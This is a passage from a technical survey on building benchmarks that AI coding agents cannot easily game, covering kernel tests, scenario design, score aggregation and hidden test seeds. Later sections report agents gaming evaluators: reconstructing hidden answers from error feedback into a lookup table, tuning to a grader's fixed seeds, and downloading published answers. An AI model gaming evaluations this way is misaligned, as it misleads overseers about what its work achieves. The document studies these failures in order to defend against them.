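Sarkar recommends boundary shapes as the default because they caught the most faults without any false alarms. But mixed shapes more often caught a missing scaling factor in a kernel for attention, the operation at the centre of language models. The kernel failed 50% of the mixed draws but only 25% of the boundary draws. A test should therefore include both kinds of shape.

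The false alarms in the last two rows occurred because Sarkar's evaluator failed any output that contained a NaN, even if the reference also gave a NaN for that input. A NaN ("not a number") is what a computer returns for an undefined calculation such as infinity minus infinity. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, avoid this problem by requiring NaNs and infinities to appear in the same places as in the reference output. With that change, extreme values could be part of the pass-or-fail test.

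### Faults in kernels that had already passed

Random inputs have also missed faults in real AI-written kernels. Biberstein and colleagues examined 6,988 kernel solutions that had passed KernelBench's check. Their tool treats the inputs as unknowns and uses a solver to search for values that would make the kernel's output differ from the reference program's at a given position. It found 600 faulty solutions, or 8.6%. Of these, 374 broke the rules of GPU programming, for example by reading shared data before it was ready. The other 226 computed the wrong function, and the tool confirmed each case with an actual input.

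The collection contains many near-copies, so the 600 are not independent mistakes, though they span 68 of the 100 tasks. The tool also gave no result for about 3,000 solutions, some of which may be faulty too.

Shah and Shrestha got a much higher figure from a different collection of 2,638 kernels that had passed its creators' checks. KernelBench's original check accepted 2,472 of them, but 1,487 of those failed at least one stricter test. The most common failure was returning an ordinary number where the reference gives NaN or infinity. How serious that is depends on whether a kernel should have to handle such inputs, which its author may never have intended. Of all the kernels, 39.5% failed at least one test that involves no numerical tolerance. Without the test for NaNs and infinities, that falls to 8.7%.

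Shah and Shrestha found that 18.1% of the kernels they could test at other shapes failed. Such a failure isn't always a defect, because engineers often tune a kernel for the one shape they need. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues assume fixed shapes for this reason. A benchmark can fairly test other shapes if the task description asks for a general program; otherwise the test penalises legitimate specialisation.

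### Faults that more inputs would miss

Varying the inputs can't reveal every fault. In *RACER*, Vu and Tan (2026) used a tool that compares programs algebraically to find 82 faults in widely used kernel libraries. They estimate that testing every possible input value, at a size where the fault occurs, would have caught only 47 of them.

Some of the remaining faults depended on what was already in memory. One kernel added its results to memory it had never set to zero, so it gave the right answer whenever that memory happened to contain zeros, as it often does during testing. Other kernels wrote outside the output array, where the evaluator does not check. One wrote 4,096 results to an output with room for 64, and those 64 were correct. Four faults depended on the timing of parallel threads, so the same input could pass once and fail later.

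Six faults caused errors smaller than the tolerance. In one, a kernel that normalises data added a small constant instead of subtracting it. A tighter tolerance would catch more of these faults, but it can also reject correct programs. Martínez and Sorensen found that a textbook matrix multiplication failed one KernelBench task by 53.5 because of rounding alone.

A compromise is to set the tolerance separately for each operation and number format. In *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (2026), Sarkar measures the errors of a correct kernel and sets the tolerance to 1.5 times their 95th percentile. Shah and Shrestha report that this raised the detection rate from 73% to 82% in Sarkar's tests, but also produced 20 false alarms in 1,882 checks of correct kernels.

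Martínez and Sorensen conclude that testing will never be enough and that AI-written kernels should come with formal proofs. They had AI agents write kernels with machine-checked proofs for all 100 of KernelBench's single-operation tasks. Their proofs cover the algebra but set no limit on rounding error, so a benchmark where accuracy matters would still need numerical tests.

### Building the check

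The following procedure covers the faults above that a test can reach.

1. State in the task description which shapes, number formats and values a candidate must handle. Test only those.

2. Draw new values from several distributions, including strictly positive numbers, large numbers and very small ones. Add exact thresholds by hand. Vu and Tan found a kernel that was wrong only when an input was exactly 0.5 or −0.5, which random draws can easily miss.

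3. Vary the shapes. Mix ordinary sizes with 1, small odd numbers, and sizes one above or below a power of two. Make sure that every boundary case appears in each evaluation instead of leaving it to chance.

4. Test every number format the task allows, and compute the reference answer at higher precision. A calculation that works with 32-bit numbers can overflow or lose accuracy with 16-bit ones.

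5. Vary the initial state. For a neural network, this means new weights and a new hidden state. Fill the output memory with arbitrary values before each run, and place known values just beyond its end so that stray writes show up. Run some inputs several times to look for results that change.

6. Confirm that a constant output fails. Run the reference on two different seeds and compare the results using the benchmark's own tolerance. If they count as equal, a candidate could save one answer and reuse it, so the task needs repair. Try all zeros and a half-finished output as well. Shah and Shrestha keep 19 deliberately broken kernels for this purpose and require their checker to reject every one while accepting the correct reference.

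7. Choose the number of draws with the detection formula, separately for each kind of input. If only 10 of 300 draws use a boundary shape, then n is 10 for a fault that needs one. A fault that appears in a fifth of those 10 draws has an 11% chance of going unnoticed.

8. Store the seed, shape, number format and software version of every failure, so that anyone can replay it. It is safer to keep the input itself too, because a library update can change what a seed produces. Sarkar's system stores the input and can shrink a failure to a smaller example, which for the padding fault was an array of just three numbers. Rerun these cases on later candidates, but replay timing faults many times, since one pass does not show that the fault has gone.

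## Choosing scenarios and combining their scores

A kernel's output is either right or wrong, so one wrong answer on a hidden input can show that the kernel is incorrect. Robot controllers, schedulers, packing programs and search algorithms can produce many valid outputs of varying quality. For example, a scheduler that finds good schedules for a steady workload may find poor ones for a bursty workload. Benchmark designers therefore have to decide which scenarios to include and how to combine the scores into one number, and either decision can change which program wins.

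### Scoring on a distribution of environments

*Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) set out the basic method for programs that learn by trial and error. Researchers at the time usually compared such programs on a single simulated environment, often Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The best strategy for Mountain Car is well known, so a "learning algorithm" that simply played it from the first move would beat every program that really learns, as *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2009) had already pointed out.

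One remedy is to define a set of environments, assign each a probability, and draw a new environment for every test run. The average score over these runs estimates the expected score J. In one task from the Reinforcement Learning Competitions, a program must keep a helicopter hovering in a different, unknown wind on each run. Entrants can practise on as many winds as they like, but they can't know which ones will come up in the test.

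Whiteson and colleagues describe three versions of the method:

- In the open version, everyone knows the distribution but not the draws. AtCoder's delivery problem works this way. The results of different years are comparable, but entrants can fit the distribution itself, which may only roughly match the winds a real helicopter meets.
- In the secret version, entrants get a fixed set of sample environments and a trusted third party tests on others. This protects against fitting the distribution too, but it is hard to keep up for years, so it mainly suits competitions.
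- In the "meta" version, the evaluator first draws a distribution and then draws several environments from it, much like picking a climate and then a week of its weather. Nothing has to stay secret, but the number of runs can be prohibitive.

For their demonstration, Whiteson and colleagues used tile coding, which divides the range of each sensor reading into cells and learns a value for each cell. The ordinary version needs the range to be set in advance. They wrote an adaptive version that stretches its cells as new readings arrive. The adaptive version has no advantage on a single environment, because the programmer can find out the range beforehand.

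They therefore built three distributions, one each from Mountain Car and two other classic environments. In every draw they rescaled and distorted the sensor readings, added random disturbances, and sometimes randomised the starting position. They compared the adaptive version with one that used a fixed range wide enough for every environment, and with a "cheater" that received the exact range each time. They tried 3,024 settings of each version on 25 environments and ran the best on 100 new ones. The adaptive version did significantly better than the fixed one on all three distributions and roughly matched the cheater.

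Whiteson and colleagues admit that they chose the distributions to favour adaptation. But anyone who builds a benchmark faces the same choice, because an ability raises an agent's score only if the scenarios differ in a way that makes it useful.

### Why the kind of variation matters

Adding randomness to a test doesn't help if the candidate can still use what it memorised. Researchers who tested programs on Atari video games used to rely on small disturbances. They started play from different positions, or used "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the player's previous move instead of making the new one. Sticky actions do expose Brute, a program that searches for a good sequence of moves without looking at the screen, because small disturbances ruin its sequences. Brute once beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games.

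Overfitting is harder to detect in neural networks. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) trained networks to collect good objects and avoid bad ones in small mazes, where the highest possible reward was 2.1. Whether trained on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes, the best networks reached 2.1 on those mazes. On new mazes, the better of two network types averaged −0.1 after training on 10 mazes, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000.

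The researchers retested networks on their training mazes with sticky actions, random starts or both. Scores stayed high even for networks that failed on new mazes. A repeated move shifts the player by only a square or so, which the networks could handle. Training with these disturbances didn't prevent memorising, although random starts helped a little. In an extreme case, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues decided at random whether each object was good or bad, so there was nothing general to learn. The networks still scored about 2 on up to 1,000 training mazes, but below zero on new ones.

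So a benchmark with ten maps still has only ten maps after its designer adds sensor noise. Adding more maps closes the gap. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) measured this in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a simple platform game that generates each level from a seed. They trained networks on different numbers of levels and tested them on new levels from the same generator. The table gives the results for the better of their two main network designs.

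| Training levels | Solved, training levels | Solved, new levels | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 32.8 |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% | 12.9 |
| 2,000 | 97.8% | 90.9% | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 0.3 |

Random moves during training also helped a lot in CoinRun, unlike in the mazes, and raised scores on new levels more than the standard protections against overfitting did. So the effect of added noise seems to depend on the game, which is a reason not to rely on it.

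The number of levels needed also depends on the task. In a maze game from the same study, the gap was still 11.7 points with 16,000 training levels and fell below 1 point only with 64,000. For Procgen, a later set of 16 generated games, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) found in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* that closing the gap took up to 10,000 levels. They also trained networks on a single fixed sequence of levels. In most games the networks seemed to make progress, getting through the first several levels, but testing them with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing.

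Simple control tasks need far fewer training seeds. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) trained a simulated arm to throw a ball into a box whose position depended on the seed. Five training seeds were enough for the arm to handle new box positions. When they put five boxes in random places and told the arm which one to aim for, it still overfitted with 100 seeds.

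These numbers can't be applied directly to a benchmark for AI agents, because the CoinRun networks trained for 256 million steps and saw every frame of their levels. An agent that receives only one score per candidate learns much less about each scenario, so a smaller panel may resist gaming for longer. That advantage may disappear if the agent can read the scenario files.

### Search algorithms that favour the centre

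Benchmarks for numerical search algorithms are a well-documented example of varying the wrong thing. These algorithms look for the values of several variables that make a function as small as possible. For decades, researchers have compared them on a standard set of test functions, running each algorithm many times with different random seeds. The seeds change where the algorithm starts but not where the answer is. On many of these functions, the answer is zero for every variable, which is the exact centre of the allowed range. In one common list of 13 functions, a program that only tried zero for every variable would get a perfect score on eight.

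Some published algorithms drift towards the centre whatever the function is. Jakub Kůdela drew attention to this in a 2022 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, after finding seven such methods in three years, according to Brno University of Technology. Soon afterwards, Kůdela (2023), in *The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use*, reported a test of 90 methods, which worked as follows:

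1. Run the method 20 times on each of the 13 functions, with 30 variables and at most 50,000 evaluations per run, and take the average error.
2. Shift each function by 10% of its range and repeat. If a variable can go from −100 to 100, the shift is 20.
3. Divide the error on the shifted function by the original error. For a method without centre bias, the ratio should be close to 1.
4. Take the geometric mean of the 13 ratios, which means multiplying them together and taking the 13th root. Count the method as biased if the result is above 10.

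Differential evolution, a standard method from the 1990s, got 0.97, while the Runge Kutta Optimizer, from 2021, got about 73,600. On one function, the Runge Kutta Optimizer's error rose from practically zero to 29.9 after the shift. Of the 90 methods, 47 were biased, and the earliest of those dated from 2012.

The size of the larger ratios means little, because Kůdela counts every error below 0.00000001 as 0.00000001, and a different cut-off would change them enormously. A modest fall in performance after a shift doesn't prove bias. *A Deep Dive into Effects of Structural Bias on CMA-ES Performance* (2024) compared versions of CMA-ES, a widely used search method, and found that they did best with a central optimum whatever their own bias. Kůdela's threshold of 10 allows for this effect.

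COCO, a platform for comparing search algorithms, provides every test function in numbered versions, called instances, that differ in features a good algorithm should not depend on (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016). A typical collection has 20 to 100 functions with 5 to 15 instances each, and the score covers all the instances.

The main changes are shifts and rotations. *GPU Based Differential Evolution* (2024) gives a typical recipe. Each variable can go from −100 to 100, and the benchmark picks a random point o with every coordinate between −80 and 80. When the algorithm proposes x, the evaluator computes the function at

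z = M(x − o)

where M is a rotation matrix. The shift by o moves the answer away from the centre. The rotation removes a different advantage. An algorithm can minimise z₁² + 100z₂² by adjusting one variable at a time. After a rotation by 45 degrees, with y = x − o, the same function becomes 50.5y₁² − 99y₁y₂ + 50.5y₂², and the best value of each variable depends on the other.

These changes can reverse a method's ranking. *Hybrid metaheuristics for architectural design optimization under small evaluation and wall-clock budgets* (Ambrosini, 2026) compared search methods limited to 1,200 evaluations per run. Shifting and rotating the test functions reversed the rank of Harris hawks optimisation, one of Kůdela's 47 methods. Ambrosini adds that studies of architectural design still usually check their methods on functions with a central optimum.

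COCO's own instances still have a pattern that an agent can exploit. In *BBOB Instance Analysis*, Long, Vermetten and colleagues (2022) examined 500 instances of each of the 24 functions in COCO's main collection. The usual search range for each variable is −5 to 5, but for most functions the optimum always lies between −4 and 4. The region outside those narrower limits makes up 67% of the search space with five variables (1 − 0.8⁵) and 99% with 20. An algorithm that never searches near the edges therefore has an advantage on most of these functions, and drawing more instances from the same generator won't remove that advantage.

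### Designing the scenarios

The same reasoning works for any task where quality varies by scenario.

1. *List what a candidate could exploit.* Go through everything that stays the same between test runs and ask what a program would gain by hard-coding it. The table gives some starting points.

| Task | Vary | Keep fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Robot control | Terrain, starting position, friction, load | The robot, its sensors, the time limit |
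| Scheduling | Arrival pattern, job sizes, machine failures | The rules for a valid schedule, the objective |
| Packing | Item sizes, their order, container shape | The rules on overlap, the objective |
| Numerical search | Position of the optimum, rotation | Number of variables, number of evaluations |

2. *Vary each item separately.* If heavy workloads always come with large clusters in the test, a scheduler can treat cluster size as a signal of load, and will go wrong on a small, busy cluster.

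3. *Fix what defines the task.* Hansen and colleagues randomise the position of the optimum because no user knows it beforehand. They never average over the number of variables, because users do know that and can pick an algorithm to suit. This is a useful test for other features too. If users could look at a feature and choose a different program because of it, report its values separately.

4. *Decide how often each kind of scenario occurs.* These proportions determine the expected score, so base them on real records where they exist, and write them down before the search begins. A designer who sets them after seeing the results can pick the winner.

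5. *Keep one family of scenarios out of the search.* New seeds from the same generator show whether a candidate has learned that generator. They don't show whether it works elsewhere, which Zhang, Ballas and Pineau treat as a separate kind of generalisation. For a scheduler, the search could use daily cycles and random bursts, and the final test could add a load that climbs steadily for a week. The held-out family should differ in structure, for the reason that Metoyer's two key-and-door tasks both missed the same exploit. Report its score separately. A low score there isn't evidence of overfitting if the task description never mentioned such loads, but it tells users where the program stops working.

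6. *Try to beat the benchmark with bad programs.* Besides the constant answers that help to check a kernel benchmark, submit a replayed recording and a search that only looks in the middle. If any of them scores well, something in step 1 is missing. Kůdela's test also works on real candidates. Change a feature that shouldn't matter by a small amount and look for a collapse in the score.

### When a specialist should win

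A panel of scenarios can be too varied. Suppose a warehouse ships only rectangular boxes. One packing program scores 95 on boxes and 40 on irregular shapes, while another scores 80 on both. The warehouse should use the first, but on a panel with equal numbers of boxes and irregular shapes, it averages 67.5 and ranks below the second, which averages 80.

The specialist wins only if boxes make up more than (80 − 40) / (95 − 40), or 73%, of the panel. The same break-even formula applies to shortcuts, so it cannot be used to distinguish a specialist from a shortcut. A rule that works only on boxes is good engineering unless the benchmark is meant to cover all shapes, in which case it is a shortcut.

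Whiteson and colleagues distinguish *fitting* from *overfitting*. Fitting means adapting a program to the target distribution at the expense of everything outside it, which they consider always desirable. Overfitting means adapting it to the particular test at the expense of the target distribution. The distinction only helps if the designer has said what the target is. For example, "packing problems" is too vague a target to determine whether the box specialist has cheated.

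Ambrosini's results show that a single broad ranking can hide which algorithm suits which kind of problem. A new hybrid of CMA-ES and differential evolution did very well on route-planning problems and on the design of a curved concrete shell with 85 variables. Differential evolution did best on a building-performance problem with 22 variables, some of them yes-or-no choices. An average over all these problems would be a poor guide for an architect whose problem resembles the building-performance one.

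Hansen and colleagues suggest averaging only over problems that users could not easily tell apart beforehand and expect to meet about equally often. For example, a warehouse manager can tell boxes from irregular shapes, so a packing benchmark should score the two separately. It can reasonably average over different sets of boxes, because the manager can't predict which boxes will arrive on a given day.

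### Combining the scores

Scores from different scenarios may not be on the same scale. Whiteson and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs of temperatures, in which the first number is in Celsius and the second in Fahrenheit. The first pair, −32 and 130, has a higher raw average than the second, −10 and 100 (49 against 45). But the second pair is warmer, because the averages are about 11 and 14 once everything is converted to Celsius. Scores in control tasks are often as arbitrary as these units. Mountain Car takes off one point per step, but its designer could as easily have chosen 1,000, and the task would then dominate any average it was part of.

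The usual solution is to normalise. For each game in Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues convert the raw score R to

(R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

where R_min and R_max are constants that roughly mark the lowest and highest scores for that game. The result nearly always falls between 0 and 1, so the games count about equally.

The benchmark then has to combine the scores into one number. The invented example below has three schedulers and eight scenarios, the last two of which are sudden surges in demand. The *interquartile mean* leaves out the best and worst quarters of the scores and averages the rest. The *lower-tail mean* averages only the worst scores, here the worst quarter.

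| Scheduler | Scores on the eight scenarios | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean | Minimum | Lower-tail mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95, 94, 92, 90, 88, 85, 20, 4 | 71 | **89** | **88.75** | 4 | 12 |
| B | 74, 72, 70, 68, 66, 64, 60, 54 | 66 | 67 | 67 | **54** | **57** |
| C | 80, 80, 80, 78, 76, 74, 62, 50 | **72.5** | 77 | 77 | 50 | 56 |

C ranks first under the mean, B under the minimum, and A under the median, although A almost stops working in a surge. Each rule has its own weakness, which an agent that knows the rule can exploit.

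With the **mean**, a candidate can give up on hard scenarios if that helps elsewhere. Suppose C's author lets its scores on both surge scenarios fall to zero, losing 112 points in total, but gains 19 points on each of the other six. The gains total 114, so the mean rises slightly even though the scheduler is now useless in a surge. The mean also rewards work on whichever scenario has the largest possible gains, which is a serious problem when scores have no upper limit.

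The **median and interquartile mean** protect against a freak result, but they also let a candidate fail some scenarios without penalty. With eight scenarios, a candidate can score zero on its three worst without changing its median, or on its two worst without changing its interquartile mean. Cobbe and colleagues chose the mean over the median for Procgen because the mean gave a better signal. They had designed the games to be similarly difficult, so they saw no need to protect against outliers.

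**The minimum** counts only the worst scenario. A scheduler that scored 55 on every scenario would beat all three, even though C is far better on six of the eight. The minimum also tends to fall as the panel grows, so results from panels of different sizes aren't comparable. One impossible scenario can make every candidate tie. Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of Procgen's levels are solvable, which works well for a mean, but a panel of 500 levels could still contain a few that no agent can finish.

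The **lower-tail mean** averages a candidate's scores on its worst quarter of scenarios. It is less sensitive to one unlucky run than the single worst score, but better results in the other three quarters don't raise it. The worst scenarios may also differ between candidates, so their lower-tail means may measure performance on different problems.

Normalising scores lets agents exploit the constants by concentrating on scenarios with a narrow range. If R_min is 10 and R_max is 12 for a scenario, a gain of one raw point is worth half the range, so an agent will do well to spend its time there. The evaluator should fix the constants before anyone submits. If they depend on the submissions, an entrant can stretch a scenario's range by submitting one deliberately terrible candidate, which shrinks everyone else's lead on that scenario.

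The **geometric mean** suits ratios such as speedups, because one huge value can't dominate it. One method in Kůdela's study did 49,500 times worse on a single function after the shift and about the same on most others. The geometric mean of its 13 ratios was 3.95, whereas the ordinary average would have been about 3,800. But values near zero have an outsized effect. If a search algorithm has an error of 1 on twelve functions and 0.00000001 on the thirteenth, its geometric mean error is 0.24, about the same as if it had cut the error on every function by three quarters.

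**Ranks and head-to-head wins.** Whiteson and colleagues suggest counting how often one candidate beats another on the same environment, so scores from different environments don't need a common scale. With many candidates, they choose the one that wins the most head-to-head comparisons. In the table this is A, which beats both rivals on six of the eight scenarios. The size of its losses on the other two doesn't affect the result. Hansen and colleagues consider it a common flaw in benchmarking that a ranking doesn't show how much better the winner is.

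Average ranks also have the weakness that they depend on who else enters. Suppose X beats Y on two scenarios out of three. X's average rank is 1.33 and Y's is 1.67, so X wins. Y's author then submits two copies that always finish just behind Y. On the third scenario X drops from second to fourth, so its average rank becomes 2 and Y wins without improving.

When Whiteson and colleagues pooled their three families of environments, two of these rules disagreed. The setting with the highest average score was significantly worse, head to head, than the setting with the most head-to-head wins. A head-to-head comparison favours the second setting by construction, so the result shows that the choice of rule matters but not which rule is right. They recommend the average when the environments are similar and their proportions reflect a real uncertainty, such as the wind around a helicopter, and head-to-head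 comparison when the environments differ in kind.

For most optimisation benchmarks, a reasonable default is the mean of normalised scores, with a minimum score that every family of scenarios has to reach. In the example, a minimum of 50 for surges rules out A, whose two surge scores average 12, and C then beats B on the mean. Agents will treat the minimum as a target and may do no more than reach it, so it has to be a level that users could accept. It should apply to the average over a family rather than to single runs, so that a good candidate doesn't fail because of one unlucky seed. Publishing the score for each family as well lets users with different needs apply their own weights.

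## Keeping test seeds hidden and limiting their reuse

A large test panel protects a benchmark only while the agent doesn't know what is in it. An agent that can read the panel can fit every scenario, and even without access it may work out the contents from its scores.

*EdgeBench* reports that an agent did this during development. The task was to predict how a fluid flows behind a cylinder. The evaluator hid the right answers but reported the absolute error on each case. Over more than 400 submissions, the agent treated these errors as equations and solved them for the answers. It then submitted a lookup table, which scored a perfect 1.000. The best submission based on a physics model scored 0.165.

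Suppose a hidden answer is −3. A guess of 0 has an error of 3, so the answer must be 3 or −3. A guess of 3 then has an error of 6, so the answer must be −3. If the evaluator reports a separate error for each hidden answer, two submissions reveal all of them, however many there are.

Reporting only the average error slows this down. The agent can still submit a huge number B for every answer, then change one entry to −B and resubmit. The total error changes by twice the hidden answer for that entry. Each resubmission reveals only one hidden answer, so finding 10,000 of them takes about 10,000 submissions, and a limit on submissions becomes an obstacle.

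Detailed feedback helps an agent overfit to an optimisation benchmark, even though most of these benchmarks have no answer key. An agent that gets a separate score for each of 50 scenarios can try a different setting on each one in a single submission and see which changes helped, which is hard to tell from the average alone.

### What agents do with the evaluator's code

An evaluator's code describes the problem, including how solutions are scored, but it may also contain the exact test cases. In *Where Autonomy Belongs*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when agents can read this code. The agents had to write a program that removes noise from a signal, and the evaluator ran it on five fixed signals, each of a different type and length.

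Ai and colleagues compared three systems in which coding agents improve a program over many attempts: CORAL with one agent, CORAL with four agents, and their own system, EvoTrias. Each system ran three times with the evaluator's code readable and three times with it private. When the code was readable, the instructions pointed the agents to it. They then scored each run's final program on the original signals, on 25 new signals of the same five types, and on 20 signals that included five more types, a wider range of settings and other kinds of noise.

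| System | Evaluator's code | Original signals | New signals, same types | New types and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, one agent | Readable | 0.793 | 0.750 | 0.705 |
| CORAL, one agent | Private | 0.664 | 0.646 | 0.639 |
| CORAL, four agents | Readable | 0.789 | 0.756 | 0.711 |
| CORAL, four agents | Private | 0.708 | 0.716 | 0.731 |
| EvoTrias | Readable | 0.803 | 0.745 | 0.721 |
| EvoTrias | Private | 0.733 | 0.732 | 0.741 |
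| *Average gain from reading the code* | | *0.093* | *0.052* | *0.009* |

Reading the code raised the score on the original signals by 0.093 on average. Of that gain, 0.052 carried over to new signals of the same five types, but almost none carried over to the broadest set. Whether the agents overfitted therefore depends on what the benchmark is meant to represent. If it is meant to cover only those five types, the 0.052 gain is real progress.

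Single-agent CORAL kept a gain of 0.066 even on the broadest set. Ai and colleagues point out that the code also explains the task and the scoring rule, which can help an agent honestly write a better program. Single-agent CORAL scored lowest without the code, so it may have had the most to learn from it.

The other two systems each scored 0.020 lower on the broadest set when they could read the code. This is weak evidence that access does harm, because scores vary a lot between runs. In another experiment in the same paper, three EvoTrias runs with apparently identical settings averaged 0.760 on the original signals instead of 0.733. The evidence that access inflates the benchmark score is much stronger, since all three systems gained at least 0.070.

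One CORAL program shows how the scores became inflated. The agent had access to the code and wrote a filter that sorted each signal into one of the five types and applied separate settings to each type. According to a comment in the program, the agent tuned these settings "against the grader's fixed seeds". The filter scored 0.809 on the original signals and 0.688 on the broadest set. An EvoTrias program written without access to the code instead estimated the noise level from each signal, and scored 0.719 and 0.730 on the same two sets.

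Hiding the test cases is pointless if the task has only one. Ai and colleagues also tried a problem that asks for the best arrangement of 26 circles in a square, where access to the code changed the score by less than 1%. A solution to this problem doesn't have to generalise to other cases.

### Publishing the problem but not the seeds

A benchmark can put the scoring formula and the input generator in the task description and keep only the seeds private, so that every agent gets the legitimate benefit of knowing both. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) did roughly this for a factory-scheduling task. The description explained how jobs arrive and how long they take. Each run submitted 90 candidate scheduling rules, and the evaluator scored each rule on ten hidden seeds in each of five scenarios.

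The final programs did almost as well on ten new seeds per scenario. The score is the average delay relative to a standard rule, so lower is better. With three language models, it rose from 0.840 to 0.846, from 0.847 to 0.863 and from 0.820 to 0.841. These increases are small compared with the system's lead of 0.07 to 0.16 over the alternatives. However, the new seeds came from the same five scenarios, so the test doesn't measure how the programs would do in a different factory.

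An agent that knows the generator can make its own practice panel. On a packing task, one agent generated 400 sequences of items and tuned a rule on them before making its first submission. The rule reduced surplus bins from about 6.5% to about 5.5% on sequences the agent generated, and from 6.6% to 5.4% on the hidden ones. Benchmark designers should want this, because the agent improved its expected score without using up any of the hidden panel.

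The hidden seeds can still leak in several ways.

- **The agent guesses them.** The five signals in Ai and colleagues' evaluator used consecutive seeds based on 42, a favourite number among programmers. Anyone with the generator could have recreated them after a few guesses. Seeds should be random numbers from a range too large to search.
- **The candidate passes them on.** A candidate has to see the hidden inputs when the evaluator runs it, and it could print them or put them in an error message. Peng and colleagues later changed their system to return only the type of error and where it occurred, except when the evaluator itself rejects a program.
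- **They are already public.** Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, describe an agent that downloaded the answers to a set of finance questions from the internet and looked them up. It scored a perfect 1.0, when the best published result was 0.78. In an *EdgeBench* task on stock trading, an agent also tried to find the target data online, but the evaluator had blocked its network access.

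### Separate sets in practice

According to Imajuku and colleagues, AtCoder gives contestants immediate feedback from a hidden set of 50 to 300 cases. After a contest of one or two weeks, it ranks the programs on a different, larger set. After a contest of about four hours, the scores on the first set are final. Skipping the second set is reasonable for people, who have much less time to tune their programs to the first set in a short contest. It is riskier with an agent that can submit hundreds of programs in four hours.

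AIRA2, an agent system from Meta, has a full three-way division. It enters machine-learning competitions, where the task is to train a model that predicts the labels of new examples. Before the search starts, Hambardzumyan and colleagues divide the labelled examples at random:

- The agents train their models on 80% of the examples.
- The evaluator scores every candidate on another 10%, whose labels the agents never see. This is the search set.
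- The evaluator chooses the final model on the last 10%, which has no influence on the search. This is the selection set.

The competition's own test data then serve as the final set. The split stays the same throughout, and the evaluator runs in a separate container that returns only a score.

In earlier systems, agents split the data and reported their own scores. Their results peaked early and then got worse, which researchers blamed on overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues reproduced the problem by letting AIRA2 grade itself. They estimated that the hidden, fixed evaluation raised AIRA2's score, the percentage of human competitors it beat, by 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72 hours. The averages in their main results differ by slightly more, 15.0 and 19.7 points. With the hidden evaluation, the agents kept improving for the full 72 hours.

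The AIRA2 paper attributes almost none of the earlier decline in test results to true overfitting. If the agents had been overfitting the search set, choosing the final model on that set should have given worse test results than choosing it on the untouched selection set. The difference was marginal, and test results kept improving under either method. The paper concludes that noisy evaluation, including lucky splits and faulty scoring code, caused the decline. In one case, a bug gave a perfect score on any split and ruined the rest of the search. AIRA2 still scored about 4 points below an ideal system that picks its final model using the test data.

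This doesn't show how much of the 13.0 points came from each change, because the new evaluation fixed the split, hid the labels and took scoring away from the agents all at once. The search was also fairly short by the standards of optimisation benchmarks. On tasks that need a lot of computing, a system with one GPU tests at most about 20 candidates a day, and AIRA2 used eight GPUs. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that overfitting could become a problem as agents get more computing power.

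AIRA2 has less data for training because some is held out as a separate selection set. Most optimisation benchmarks don't have this problem, because a generator can make as many scenarios as the designer wants. The designer only needs to keep three separate lists of seeds.

### Why reuse weakens a panel

A formula limits how misleading a panel can be if nobody adapts to it. Suppose the agent writes N candidates before anyone uses the panel. The panel has m independent scenarios, and every score is between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that one candidate's measured score is more than e away from its expected score is at most 2exp(−2me²). The chance that this happens to any of the N candidates is at most N times as large. Setting this equal to a small probability d and solving for e gives

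e = √( ln(2N/d) / (2m) )

All N measured scores are then within e of the expected scores with probability at least 1 − d. For 1,000 candidates and d = 0.05, e is 0.23 with 100 scenarios and 0.07 with 1,000. The number of candidates has little effect. With a million candidates and 1,000 scenarios, e is only 0.09.

The guarantee fails when candidates depend on earlier scores from the same panel. Hoeffding's inequality requires the panel to be drawn at random, independently of the candidate, but a candidate based on those scores depends on the panel.

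An invented example shows how much difference this makes. A panel has 1,000 cases, and in each one a program must choose correctly between two options. An agent that knows nothing about the problem does the following:

1. It submits 400 programs that guess. Each program calculates its guess from the input in an arbitrary way, so it always makes the same guess in the same case. The scores are all close to 50%, some slightly above and some slightly below.
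2. It reverses every guess of the programs that scored below 50%. All 400 are now slightly better than chance on this panel, by about 1.3 percentage points on average.
3. It submits a program that takes a majority vote of the 400.

The last program scores about 69% on the panel and 50% on new cases, an error of 19 points, even though the agent never saw a test case. If the agent had written all 401 programs beforehand, the error would have been at most 7 points with 95% probability, according to the formula.

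Counting every candidate that the agent might have written can repair the guarantee. If the evaluator answers only yes or no, there are two possible next candidates after one answer, four after two, and so on. The agent's method determines all of these before the panel is used, so the formula applies with N equal to their total, which is about 10¹⁵ for 50 submissions. If the evaluator instead reports scores to two decimal places, each answer has 101 possible values and N is about 10⁹⁸.

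The table gives the number of scenarios that the formula requires to keep every error below 0.05 with 95% probability.

| How the agent uses the panel | Scenarios required |
|---|---|
| One finished candidate on an unused panel | 740 |
| 50 candidates, all written beforehand | 1,500 |
| 50 submissions in turn, with yes-or-no answers | 7,700 |
| 50 submissions in turn, with scores to two decimals | 46,000 |

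These numbers are for the worst case, and most agents will distort the scores far less. But they show the advantage of a final set, which can give a designer a trustworthy score with 740 unused scenarios. A search set that returns scores would need 60 times as many for the same guarantee.

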